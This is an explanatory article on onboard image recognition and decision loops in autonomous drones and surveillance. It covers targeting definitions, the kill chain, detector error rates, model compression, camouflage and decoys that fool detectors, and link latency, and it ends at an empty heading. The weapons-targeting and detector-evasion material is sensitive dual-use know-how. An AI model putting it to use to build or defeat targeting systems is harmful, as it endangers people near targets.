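# Edge inference and machine-speed decision loops in autonomous weapons and surveillance platforms

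## What are edge inference and a machine-speed decision loop?

Edge inference means running a trained AI model on a computer located with the sensor that supplies its data. In military use, the sensor is usually a camera mounted on a drone, satellite, vehicle or watchtower. A decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. It runs at machine speed when it finishes before a person could judge what is happening and intervene. Armed forces and their suppliers say they are moving image recognition on board mainly because a link to a distant computer or operator is too slow and an enemy can jam it.

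### Where the model runs

Engineers train an image-recognition model by adjusting its internal numbers against a large collection of example images until it labels them well. In inference, the finished model takes in new data, such as one frame of video, and returns an answer, such as "truck, lower left". In *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz presents this split as what makes edge systems possible. Training takes massive amounts of data and computing power, so it happens in data centres, but engineers can compress a small model with one narrow job until it fits on a processor inside a device. The large general models behind chatbots, known as frontier models, stay in the cloud, meaning distant data centres that users reach over a network. Weapons seem to follow the same division so far. According to the US Congressional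 Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, updated in April 2026, there is no public sign of the Pentagon using any of these frontier models inside an autonomous weapon.

Edge and cloud are the two ends of a scale. At the edge end, the computer is on the weapon itself, and images reach it through a few centimetres of cable. The next step is a computer in a vehicle near the front. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, describes one such vehicle, Palantir's Titan truck, which carries the hardware and software for AI-assisted targeting without access to the cloud. Further back, a server at a command post or regional base combines the feeds of many sensors. The data centre is at the cloud end and may be on another continent. Each step away from the weapon provides more computing power and more data to compare,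 but adds delay and another link that has to work.

Definitions of the edge vary. Wentz includes small local servers as well as processors inside devices, which makes sense for a headquarters that has lost its line to the capital. But a drone that relies on a truck five kilometres away to analyse its video loses its image recognition as soon as someone jams the radio link. Here, edge inference means inference run on a computer on the platform or beside the sensor, so the truck falls in the middle of the scale.

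### From sensing to attack

An attack has six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. People or machines must detect an object, track it as it moves, identify it, select it for attack, engage it with force and assess the result. The order is loose, since a tracker can follow an object before anyone knows what it is. A second sensor often assesses the result, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own camera.

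John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, gave a second description of the decision loop, which he called the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. A drone observes by taking a video frame, orients by working out what the frame shows, decides on a target or a change of course, and acts by making the turn. It then repeats the loop with the next frame.

Boyd's own diagram is much more complicated than four steps in a row. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he included cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information and the analysis and synthesis of these in the orientation stage. He labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test", and drew arrows for "implicit guidance and control", by which orientation can shape action without an explicit decision. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, writes in Slightly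 East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that Boyd had used the term "OODA loop" for years, nearly always in phrases about operating "inside" an opponent's loop, and first defined it on paper in 1996. Boyd was describing how people build up and renew a stock of practised, intuitive responses. Richards argues that the term would have needed no further explanation if Boyd had meant only four steps in a row.

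The four-word version still fairly describes what a drone's software does in flight, though it leaves out the renewal. A recognition model's closest equivalent to previous experience is its training images, which on a typical drone are fixed before take-off. If the enemy starts covering tanks with sheds of scrap metal, the model keeps labelling based on the old images until engineers retrain it. The diagram alone does not show whether a faster cycle wins battles.

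### One drone, three ways to use it

One example is a small quadcopter with a camera, a radio, an onboard computer and an explosive charge. Three armoured vehicles stand behind a line of trees.

In the first arrangement, a remote pilot flies the drone. The radio carries video to the pilot, who notices a vehicle, judges it to be an enemy tank and steers the drone into it. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls this dependence on the radio link the tether, and reports that most such machines fall or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it. By its count, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

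The second arrangement is last-mile guidance. The pilot flies the same quadcopter until a tank is on the screen and then marks it. The onboard model then follows the tank from frame to frame, and the software steers toward it whether or not the radio still works. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 as working in much the same way. Operators flew this loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it, for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

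In the third arrangement, a person sets the limits of the search before launch but doesn't mark a target. They draw the boundary of an area, set how long the drone may search there, and load a target profile, in this case "tanks". The drone flies over the area, the model labels what the camera picks up, the software chooses one of the three vehicles, and the drone dives at it. Ukrainian intelligence has credited a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, with roughly this ability. Bondar and Mande are more cautious in one passage, writing that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the platform and that the V2U has come closest.

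| Step | Remote pilot | Last-mile guidance | Search of an assigned area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot | Pilot | Drone |
| Track | Pilot | Pilot, then drone after marking | Drone |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Drone, against the target profile |
| Select | Pilot | Pilot, by marking | Drone |
| Engage | Pilot | Drone | Drone |
| Assess | People, through another sensor | People, through another sensor | People, through another sensor |

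The last two columns can describe the same aircraft with the same camera, chip and model. For each frame, a typical recognition model returns a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a score for how well the label fits. In last-mile guidance, the software steers at the object the pilot marked, while in an area search it uses a rule to select an object whose label matches the profile. The two uses differ in software and orders, so inspecting the hardware may not distinguish them.

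Running on board and being autonomous are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A piloted drone can run a recognition model just to draw boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen, and an unarmed border tower can do the same. Conversely, a drone with no model of its own could stream video to a server that chose the target and radioed back steering commands. That system would be autonomous because no person chose the target, even though the inference happened off the drone. Autonomy does not require image recognition either. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

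What a drone is permitted to do matters as well as what it can do. Tan gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can step in, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on every target the drone finds. If that account is right, the drones must wait for a person's decision, even though they could plausibly conduct the area search.

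### Which steps may a machine take?

US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by one of the six steps, selecting the target. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Diplomats at the United Nations have been negotiating a separate definition. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. By that standard, the quadcopter in last-mile guidance is semi-autonomous, and it would remain so even if the onboard model found the tank and the pilot only confirmed it.

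An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class or a model of tank does not qualify. The quadcopter searching for "tanks" is therefore autonomous. The same quadcopter counts as semi-autonomous if it is sent against three tanks that a reconnaissance flight has just photographed behind the trees. Both cases involve onboard target selection, in that the software picks the particular tank to hit.

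Tan, in Just Security, illustrates this weakness with a scenario. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, and Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. This discussion refers to the directive's January 2023 wording, which a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days.

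### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses other terms, which describe the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself but they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can neither approve nor stop an attack.

When a remote pilot flies the quadcopter, a human is in the loop. The same is true in last-mile guidance, because the pilot approved the attack on that specific tank, but the pilot may be unable to reverse that decision. If an ambulance pulls up beside the tank after the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off. In the area search, the human's role depends on the radio link. A human is on the loop while the drone sends back video and can accept an order to abort. If a jammer cuts the link mid-flight, the human is out of the loop.

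Even with a working radio, a supervisor may not be able to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. If the quadcopter displays its chosen vehicle one second before impact, the supervisor has an abort button but no realistic chance to use it. Speed causes this problem only when the machine chooses the target that quickly. In last-mile guidance, the steering software may correct the course many times a second, but nobody expects a person to approve each correction because the pilot has already picked the tank at a human pace.

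The Pentagon's categories of weapon autonomy match the "loop" terms only roughly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. But Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, pointed out in 2013 that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes supervised weapons, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous in official American usage. The United States does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), formerly the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, set out to correct that belief in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

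### The loop at headquarters

The quadcopter's loop starts with a camera frame and ends with a turn or a dive. A headquarters runs a slower loop, in which staff gather reports from many sensors, work out what the enemy is doing, choose what to attack, assign a unit and look at the results. Software is now part of this loop too. Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, now combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic detectors and keeps friendly drones out of one another's way. Bondar and Mande call this layer orchestration and distinguish it from autonomy on the platform.

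Such software can also propose targets. Lavender, an Israeli military database that Wood and colleagues discuss, gives people risk scores based on data such as phone records, social-media connections and changes of address. It flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Outsiders know about it mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal action.

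The headquarters loop and the drone's loop meet when the drone gets its task. For example, software at headquarters might flag the three vehicles behind the trees, an officer might accept the suggestion after a glance, and a pilot might then fly the quadcopter into one of them by hand. Humans are in the loop throughout, but software has done most of the choosing. Cases like this lead Bondar and Mande, in their CSIS analysis, to propose a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that would include any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, wherever it runs. Their definition would not cover this example, because the officer's glance is still an intervention, but it would apply if headquarters dropped that step. It would also group together systems that go wrong in different ways. In Wood and colleagues' view, people using software that nominates targets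 are tempted to hand over moral and legal judgments they should make themselves, while the worries about last-mile guidance are mostly about its reliability, its predictability and how often it hits the wrong thing.

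## How does a drone recognise objects with its own computer, and how often is it wrong?

A drone with its own recognition model on board passes each camera frame through a chain of programs that find objects, follow them from one frame to the next and turn their position into steering commands. Current detectors can process 20 to 60 frames a second on computers that a drone can carry, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. Accuracy varies far more. In tests published in 2026, one thermal-camera detector missed 12% of its targets over water and 68% in urban scenes, and three detectors for ordinary cameras detected no people in dim light.

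### From camera frame to flight command

*Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chain for an interceptor drone that guards a boundary. The interceptor moves sideways and up and down to stay between the boundary and an incoming drone, and all its recognition and steering runs on board. The steps before the final command are much the same as in last-mile guidance, although the interceptor's task is to block a drone rather than dive at a tank.

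A drone's ordinary camera records reflected light as a grid of numbers. A thermal camera records heat radiation instead, so it also works at night. The grid goes to the recognition model, a neural network called an object detector, which labels objects and draws a box around each one. SCOUT's detector belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which is popular on drones because it processes the whole image in a single pass and is therefore fast.

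The detector handles every frame separately, so a box may flicker or vanish when the target blurs or passes behind a branch. The tracker joins the boxes into a path by predicting from recent movement where the object should appear next and matching new boxes to that prediction. SCOUT also throws out weak detections that appear too far from the target's last position. In Yousuf and colleagues' test on 1,827 frames, the detector and tracker produced 1,195 detections, of which 30 were false. The filter removed all 30, along with one correct detection. But if the tracker switches from the tank that the pilot marked to the lorry beside it, the drone will keep following the lorry.

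The drone then estimates the object's position. A box in an image gives a direction but no distance. The drone can work out distance from two cameras set side by side, from a laser rangefinder, or from its own height and camera angle if the ground is flat. To place a vehicle on a map, it also needs its own position, which is harder to determine when someone is jamming satellite navigation. Steering requires less information, and SCOUT uses only the gap between the target and the centre of the image, which it moves to close.

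A decision rule then determines what to do about the object. In simple systems, a programmer writes this rule as ordinary code, with no machine learning. For an area search, the rule might be "attack the highest-scoring tank inside the boundary". The rule also has to cover failures, such as when detections stop arriving. In that case, SCOUT's software sets its speed to zero. The designers of an armed drone have to choose between flying on to the target's last known position, searching again and giving up. That choice may matter more to people near the target than a few points of accuracy.

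Finally, the flight controller, usually a separate small processor, carries out the command by adjusting the motors. It holds no information about what the target is.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector's score usually runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the image fits patterns from the training images, so a good dummy tank could score higher than a real tank under a camouflage net. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the label is right only if engineers have compared the detector's scores with the correct labels under the same conditions.

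Designers pick a threshold, and the software ignores anything that scores below it. A low threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false detections. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, measures the two errors separately. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the detector fails to find. The false-discovery rate is the share of its detections that are wrong. If there are 100 real targets and a detector makes 60 detections, 54 of them correct, its miss rate is 46% and its false-discovery rate is 10%.

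Reducing one of these errors often increases the other. In the German tests, a small version of one YOLO detector missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its detections were false. At the same threshold, a larger version missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. A rescue team might prefer the small version, because checking a false detection takes a few minutes. For a weapon that attacks whatever it detects, a false-discovery rate of 37% would be disastrous.

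### Fitting the model onto the drone

A detector that runs easily on a desktop computer may be too demanding for a drone's computer. Adding computing hardware makes the drone heavier, which shortens the flight. The hardware also drains the battery and produces heat that a small closed body sheds slowly. These limits are tightest on very small drones. Zango and Lan's survey of drones under 50 grams, *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), puts the power available for onboard electronics at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 watts. A computer's weight can shorten the flight more than its power use does. On one popular research drone, a 4.4-gram AI board adds about 1.5% to the electronics' power use but cuts the flight from about 440 seconds to 340.

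Bigger drones can run much more powerful computers. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) tested detectors on three of Nvidia's Jetson boards, a common line of small computers. The smallest draws 7 to 15 watts and the largest 15 to 60.

Memory is another limit. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 32 bits (four bytes) each, 10 million parameters take up 40 megabytes. Reducing them to 8 bits each, which engineers call quantisation, cuts this to 10 megabytes and leaves the chip less data to move for every frame. The parameters have to be rounded, because an 8-bit number can have only 256 different values.

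Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose on a standard collection of everyday photographs when their numbers are stored in fewer bits. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps the true one well enough. Going from 32 bits to 16 barely changed the scores. Going to 8 bits lowered the largest model's score from 55.1 to 52.0 and that of the smallest model, which a drone is more likely to carry, from 40.5 to 33.3.

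On the desktop graphics card in this test, the 8-bit models ran slightly slower than the 16-bit ones at every size, so the speed benefit of 8-bit models depends on the chip and its software. Image quality mattered more than precision. Moderate added noise, like the grain in a dark photograph, cut the smallest model's score by 59% at 32 bits and by 61% at 8 bits.

Engineers can also make the network smaller. Pruning removes the parts that contribute least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Sabaghian, Keyvanrad and Moghadami (2025), in *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8*, used both on a detector for drone footage of streets and traffic. They cut it from 25.9 million parameters to 6.8 million, and its average precision fell from 50.2 to 47.9. It was 47.3 after pruning alone, so distillation recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The score for small objects,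 which include most military targets seen from a few hundred metres up, fell from 41.3 to 38.1, while the score for large objects rose slightly.

Some field results look better. *Dual-Integrated Low-Latency Single-Lens Infrared Computational Imaging for Object Detection* (2026) reports stable accuracy for an infrared detector that was pruned by half and run at 8 bits on a drone outdoors. When the task is easy, compression can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *Enhancing Quantization-Aware Training on Edge Devices via Relative Entropy Coreset Selection* (2025), a drone's accuracy at recognising cracks in close-up pictures of concrete fell only from 99.33% to 99.00%. Finding a half-hidden vehicle among hundreds of others is much harder, and we can infer little from the crack results about how accurately a drone would do it.

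### How fast the small computers are

SCOUT runs on a mid-range Jetson board. Yousuf and colleagues converted its detector to 16 bits and compiled it for that chip, which raised the speed from 22.5 frames a second to 48. Each frame then takes about 21 milliseconds, of which the neural network uses 8. Most of the rest is spent transferring the image, preparing it and tracking. This excludes the time needed to get the image from the camera. In a 105-second flight, the drone produced about 32 results a second. The researchers report that a comparable interceptor from 2019 produced 8.

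There is a trade-off between a detector's speed and its ability to find small objects. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) presents a detector with an extra stage for small objects in drone images. It ran at 24.3 frames a second on the smallest current Jetson board, drawing 11.4 watts, and at 65.4 on the largest. An older, simpler detector ran at 41.5 frames a second on the smallest board, but its average precision was 4.4 points lower.

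The first well-known vision network to run on the tiny processors of drones under 50 grams processed 6 to 18 frames a second on 0.06 to 0.27 watts. Later versions, with 8-bit numbers and heavy pruning, reached 135 to 160 frames a second, according to Zango and Lan. These networks do a much simpler job than a target detector, since they produce a steering angle and a probability of collision rather than a list of objects. Zango and Lan also warn in their survey that such small networks may fit the look of their training environment too closely and do worse elsewhere.

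### Errors in new surroundings, bad weather and the dark

SCOUT's accuracy figures come from favourable conditions. In the 105-second flight, 92% of its results contained a valid detection. The test took place in an indoor hall, against one model of drone flown by hand. Yousuf and colleagues had trained the detector on about 3,500 pictures of that model. They report no success rate for the blocking itself.

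Detection is harder outdoors. Lenhard and colleagues trained their detectors on about 124,000 thermal frames showing small drones and tested them on 70,000 frames from other recordings in the same collection. Even the best of them missed more than 40% of the drones. The large YOLO detector, which missed 54% overall, missed 12% over water, 22% against the sky, 51% in mountains and 68% in urban areas. The miss rate was 65% for drones about as warm as their background and 38% for the rest.

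Size in the image also strongly affected detection. The detector missed 71% of drones that covered less than an 8-by-8-pixel square, and 34% of those between 16 and 32 pixels across. These detectors shrink each picture to 640 pixels across. With a lens that takes in 60 degrees, each pixel then covers about 90 centimetres at a distance of 500 metres, so a tank seven metres long is only about eight pixels long. A zoom lens makes the tank appear larger but shows less of the ground.

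Changing the camera can cause more errors than changing the scenery. The same detector missed 99.9% of the drones in a second collection of thermal images. That collection showed heat in artificial colours, while the training images were grey, which may explain part of the failure. But Lenhard and colleagues also compared two cameras that had filmed the same flights. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on images from that camera scored 69, while one trained on images from the first camera scored only 46. In their tests, the choice of training images mattered more than the model's version or size.

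*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) examines whether freely available civilian models are good enough to recognise military vehicles. The researchers, from European research institutes and arms companies, tested eight families of detector on 3,316 frames filmed in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars and vehicles such as T-72 tanks, sometimes in snow or behind trees. The best average precision was 29.3 out of 100. For small objects seen from the air, no model scored above 10 on a stricter version of this measure.

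These results are a poor guide to weapons whose makers have military images to train on, but they suggest that an armed group could not simply download a civilian detector and expect it to find tanks reliably. The scores understate what the models could do, since some boxes lost marks for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in an attack.

Poor light produced the most extreme result. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study by two high-school students in Texas, tested three detectors of different design on daylight drone photographs of people, with simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare and darkness added. Each detector's threshold was fixed beforehand, as it would be on a real mission. The detectors found 75% to 89% of the people in the original photographs. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, all three found none of the more than 1,400 people in two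 test sets combined. The students then tried one detector on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs were taken in cities, which were also unfamiliar to the detector, so darkness may not be the only cause.

Glare raised one detector's false detections from 33 to 655 and also made it find fewer people. Extra training on darkened pictures helped the detectors in simulated darkness, where they found 6% to 19% of the people, but the number they found in the real night photographs rose only from 2 to 4.

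A miss is harder to notice than a false detection, because a false detection puts a box on the screen and a miss shows nothing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator cannot tell an empty field from a field in which the detector has stopped working. As a simple precaution, they suggest measuring the light during the flight and warning the operator when it falls below the level at which the detector works.

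Most of these rates are for single frames, but a drone sees the same object in many frames. The detector's results in those frames are far from independent. For example, a warm drone in front of a warm wall is still in front of it in the next frame. If the results were independent, a detector that missed 54% of the time would miss ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Extra frames help most when the cause of a miss is brief, such as blur, and least when it is darkness, camouflage or an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

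### Camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception

An enemy can also cause errors by camouflaging vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6 on ordinary pictures of seven of those types and 56.8 on 303 pictures in which the vehicles were covered with branches, nets or special camouflage covers. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to see, and the detector mainly struggled to tell one type from another. The test could not measure whether camouflage would also hide a vehicle altogether from the air, as it might.

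The researchers then used AI image editors to add camouflage to the training photographs, and the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Even covering parts of the training pictures with plain black bars raised it to 62.6. Much of the weakness therefore comes from training on pictures that are too clean, and developers can reduce it if they know what to expect. The basic method made the detector slightly worse on the special covers, which are rare in the image editors' training data. It helped only after the researchers showed one of the editors 14 real examples. Developers may therefore need real pictures of a new kind of cover before they can retrain a detector to handle it.

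Some camouflage is designed to deceive detection software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) generates such camouflage for vehicles in photographs. The patterns borrow colours and textures from the surroundings and leave the vehicle's shape intact, so they need not look strange to a person.

Decoys have the opposite effect to camouflage, producing a detection where there is no target. Stein and colleagues did not test any, and a detector's miss rate on camouflaged tanks does not show how often it would label a dummy as a tank. The target profile describes what a tank looks like, and an inflatable tank has the outline that the model was trained to label "tank", so a high score for the dummy means that the model is working as designed.

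### The same fault in every drone

Different human pilots tend to make different mistakes, but copies of a model do not vary in that way. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained one of their detectors three separate times, and all three versions failed to detect anyone at the darkest setting. A fleet would normally carry exact copies of a single model, so their errors should be even more alike.

Suppose a model misidentifies a certain type of bus as a rocket launcher when there is snow on its roof. Among twenty pilots, some would probably recognise the bus, but twenty drones with the same model might all get it wrong, unless small differences in angle or light changed the result for some of them. They would repeat the mistake wherever such buses drive in snow. Agreement between drones in a swarm is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Sharing a model does make repair easier, because once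 somebody has discovered the fault, one update can correct every drone that has not yet taken off.

### Why most detections can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false detections when real targets are rare. For example, an area might contain 10,000 objects that could set off a detector, such as cars, tractors and sheds. Ten of them are real targets. If the detector finds 95% of real targets, which is better than almost any result above, and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will flag an average of 9.5 real targets and about 100 other objects. A weapon that attacked one of these flagged objects at random would choose a real target only about 9% of the time.

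Published tests can hide this effect. The main collection that Lenhard and colleagues used contains about 240,000 labelled drones in 238,000 frames, or roughly one per frame, and the 3% false-discovery rate comes from that setting. A camera guarding a quiet airfield might film for days without a drone in view, and false detections would then make up a much larger share of all detections.

The table shows how several changes would affect the example. The error rates in it are invented to show the arithmetic.

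| Change | Real targets flagged, of 10 | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold: 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Equally good second sensor must agree, with independent errors | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Same, but the second sensor repeats half the false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Search area with 500 objects, including all ten targets | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
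| A person approves 95% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. A thermal camera may show that a convincing dummy tank is cold, and an ordinary camera may show that a warm shape is a tractor. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites evidence that combining sensor types can improve detection in fog and other bad weather missing from the training images. But a second camera of the same kind, running the same model, would repeat many of the first one's errors, and any second sensor adds weight and uses power.

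Narrowing the search area doesn't require new hardware, but it does require reliable information about where the targets are. If scouts saw tanks in an area an hour ago and the tanks have since left, any detection the drone makes there will be false.

A human check can remove many false detections, but it does not recover misses, because the person usually sees only what the detector has flagged. When the target is eight pixels long, the person may not be able to tell what it is either. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously wrong. The paper also cites earlier research that found a system's accuracy strongly affects how far people over-trust it. A check during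 the flight also needs a working radio link, which onboard recognition is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a correct label leaves out

Even a detector that made no errors would identify only the kind of object in the picture. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that machine targeting works only if its designers first sort possible targets into categories, and whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that the category leaves out.

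An object's label doesn't establish whether attacking it is lawful. A tank may be a burnt-out wreck, or its crew may be trying to surrender. One lorry may carry shells while another of the same make carries flour. A person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a fighter too badly wounded to take part. The label also leaves out anyone standing nearby, whom the law requires an attacker to consider.

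The categories can be too coarse. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", because the civilian training images contained no tanks. They note that a person would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. Finer categories bring back recognition errors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the misidentification of civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain among the risks of targeting models. The quadcopter's model could correctly label all three armoured vehicles behind the trees and still be unable to detect that one crew had climbed out with their hands up.

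## When is a remote link too slow?

A remote link is too slow for a task if the situation can change enough during the delay to make the command wrong when it arrives. A gust can tip a drone within a fraction of a second, a moving car can turn off its path within a second or two, and a parked tank may stay put for hours. Delay is therefore a strong reason to keep stabilisation, tracking and the last moments of an interception on board, but a weak reason to let a drone choose a fixed or slow target, because a person could have approved that target earlier.

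### Adding up the delay

The total delay, or latency, runs from an event in front of the camera to the drone's response. For a drone under remote control, it is a sum:

delay = capture + compression + transmission + remote inference + human response + return of the command + actuation

Capture is the time needed to take the picture and read it out of the camera. Compression shrinks the video to fit the link, and the receiver then has to decompress it. Actuation is the time the motors or control surfaces need to carry out the command. There is no remote inference delay if a pilot watches the video directly, and no human response delay if a server steers the drone by itself. If the model runs on board, the only delays are capture, onboard inference and actuation.

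The network's share of this sum can be small. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured a total delay of 499 milliseconds, excluding the driver's reaction time, for a car in Luxembourg driven remotely over a commercial 5G network. The camera took about 120 milliseconds and the steering mechanism about 270, while the network took about 15 for the video and 10 for the command. Switching from 4G to 5G cut the median total from 516 to 498 milliseconds. If a computer in the car had replaced the remote driver, the camera and steering would still have taken about 390 milliseconds. A drone's motors respond much faster than a car's steering, so moving the computer on board would remove a larger share of a drone's delay.

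Sending the video to a faster computer doesn't save much time. The neural network on the SCOUT interceptor needs only about 8 milliseconds per frame, so even an instant server could save only that much, and compressing the video would normally take longer. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a direct short-range radio added 2 to 3 milliseconds and 5G added 18 to 20, but the video took 150 to 160 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen.

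### How far a drone flies during the delay

The distance a drone travels during the delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), it travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 km. The drone's video has to travel up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the command has to make the same trip in reverse. The total distance is about 143,000 km, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers about 14 metres in that time. This is a minimum, since it assumes that the satellite is directly overhead and that no equipment adds any delay. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives 0.25 to 1 second in each direction as typical for military drones flown beyond the horizon. At that latency,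 the same drone flies 15 to 60 metres during the round trip.

Satellites in low orbit have largely removed this problem where they are available. SpaceX's Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 km, so the same four legs take only about 7 milliseconds. For *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026), Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues flew a Starlink terminal and a 4G modem on large drones over rural areas in the United States. With Starlink, 95% of round trips took less than 50 milliseconds, while with 4G only 80% took less than 150. The delay may be longer far from a ground station. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025), based on measurements over the Baltic and the Pacific, found that it depends heavily on the ground station's location and on whether the signal has to pass between satellites. Large military drones can use such links too. General Atomics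 tested one on its MQ-9A Reaper in December 2022 and reported much lower latency, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023).

Two other studies measured links near the ground. *AirSwarm* (2025) used Wi-Fi to control a small drone ten metres away. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone using a commercial 5G network in Turkey.

| Link | What the figure covers | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
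|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (onboard processing) | Image to detection | 21 ms | 0.6 m | Yousuf and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi, 10 metres away | Video, end to end | 175 ms on average | 5.2 m | *AirSwarm* |
| Commercial 5G | Video, drone to ground station | 78 ms on average | 2.3 m | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Rural 4G | Network round trip | Under 150 ms in 80% of cases | Up to 4.5 m | Chintareddy and colleagues |
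| Low-orbit satellite | Network round trip | Under 50 ms in 95% of cases | Up to 1.5 m | Chintareddy and colleagues |
| Geostationary satellite | Light travel only, round trip | 480 ms | 14 m | Calculation above |

The rows cover different parts of the total delay, so they can be compared only roughly. The Wi-Fi drone had the shortest link, and its commands took only 26 milliseconds on average, but compression and limited Wi-Fi capacity slowed its video.

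If the drone and its target both hold a steady course, a pilot or a program can aim ahead to make up for a known delay, so the distance flown during the delay is not necessarily the distance missed. The error comes from unpredicted changes. A target that starts to accelerate sideways just after the camera takes a picture will end up ½ × acceleration × delay² away from its predicted position, so doubling the delay quadruples the error. In a hard turn at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, the error is 0.4 metres after 0.2 seconds, 2.3 metres after 0.48 seconds and 10 metres after one second.

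### Loops inside loops

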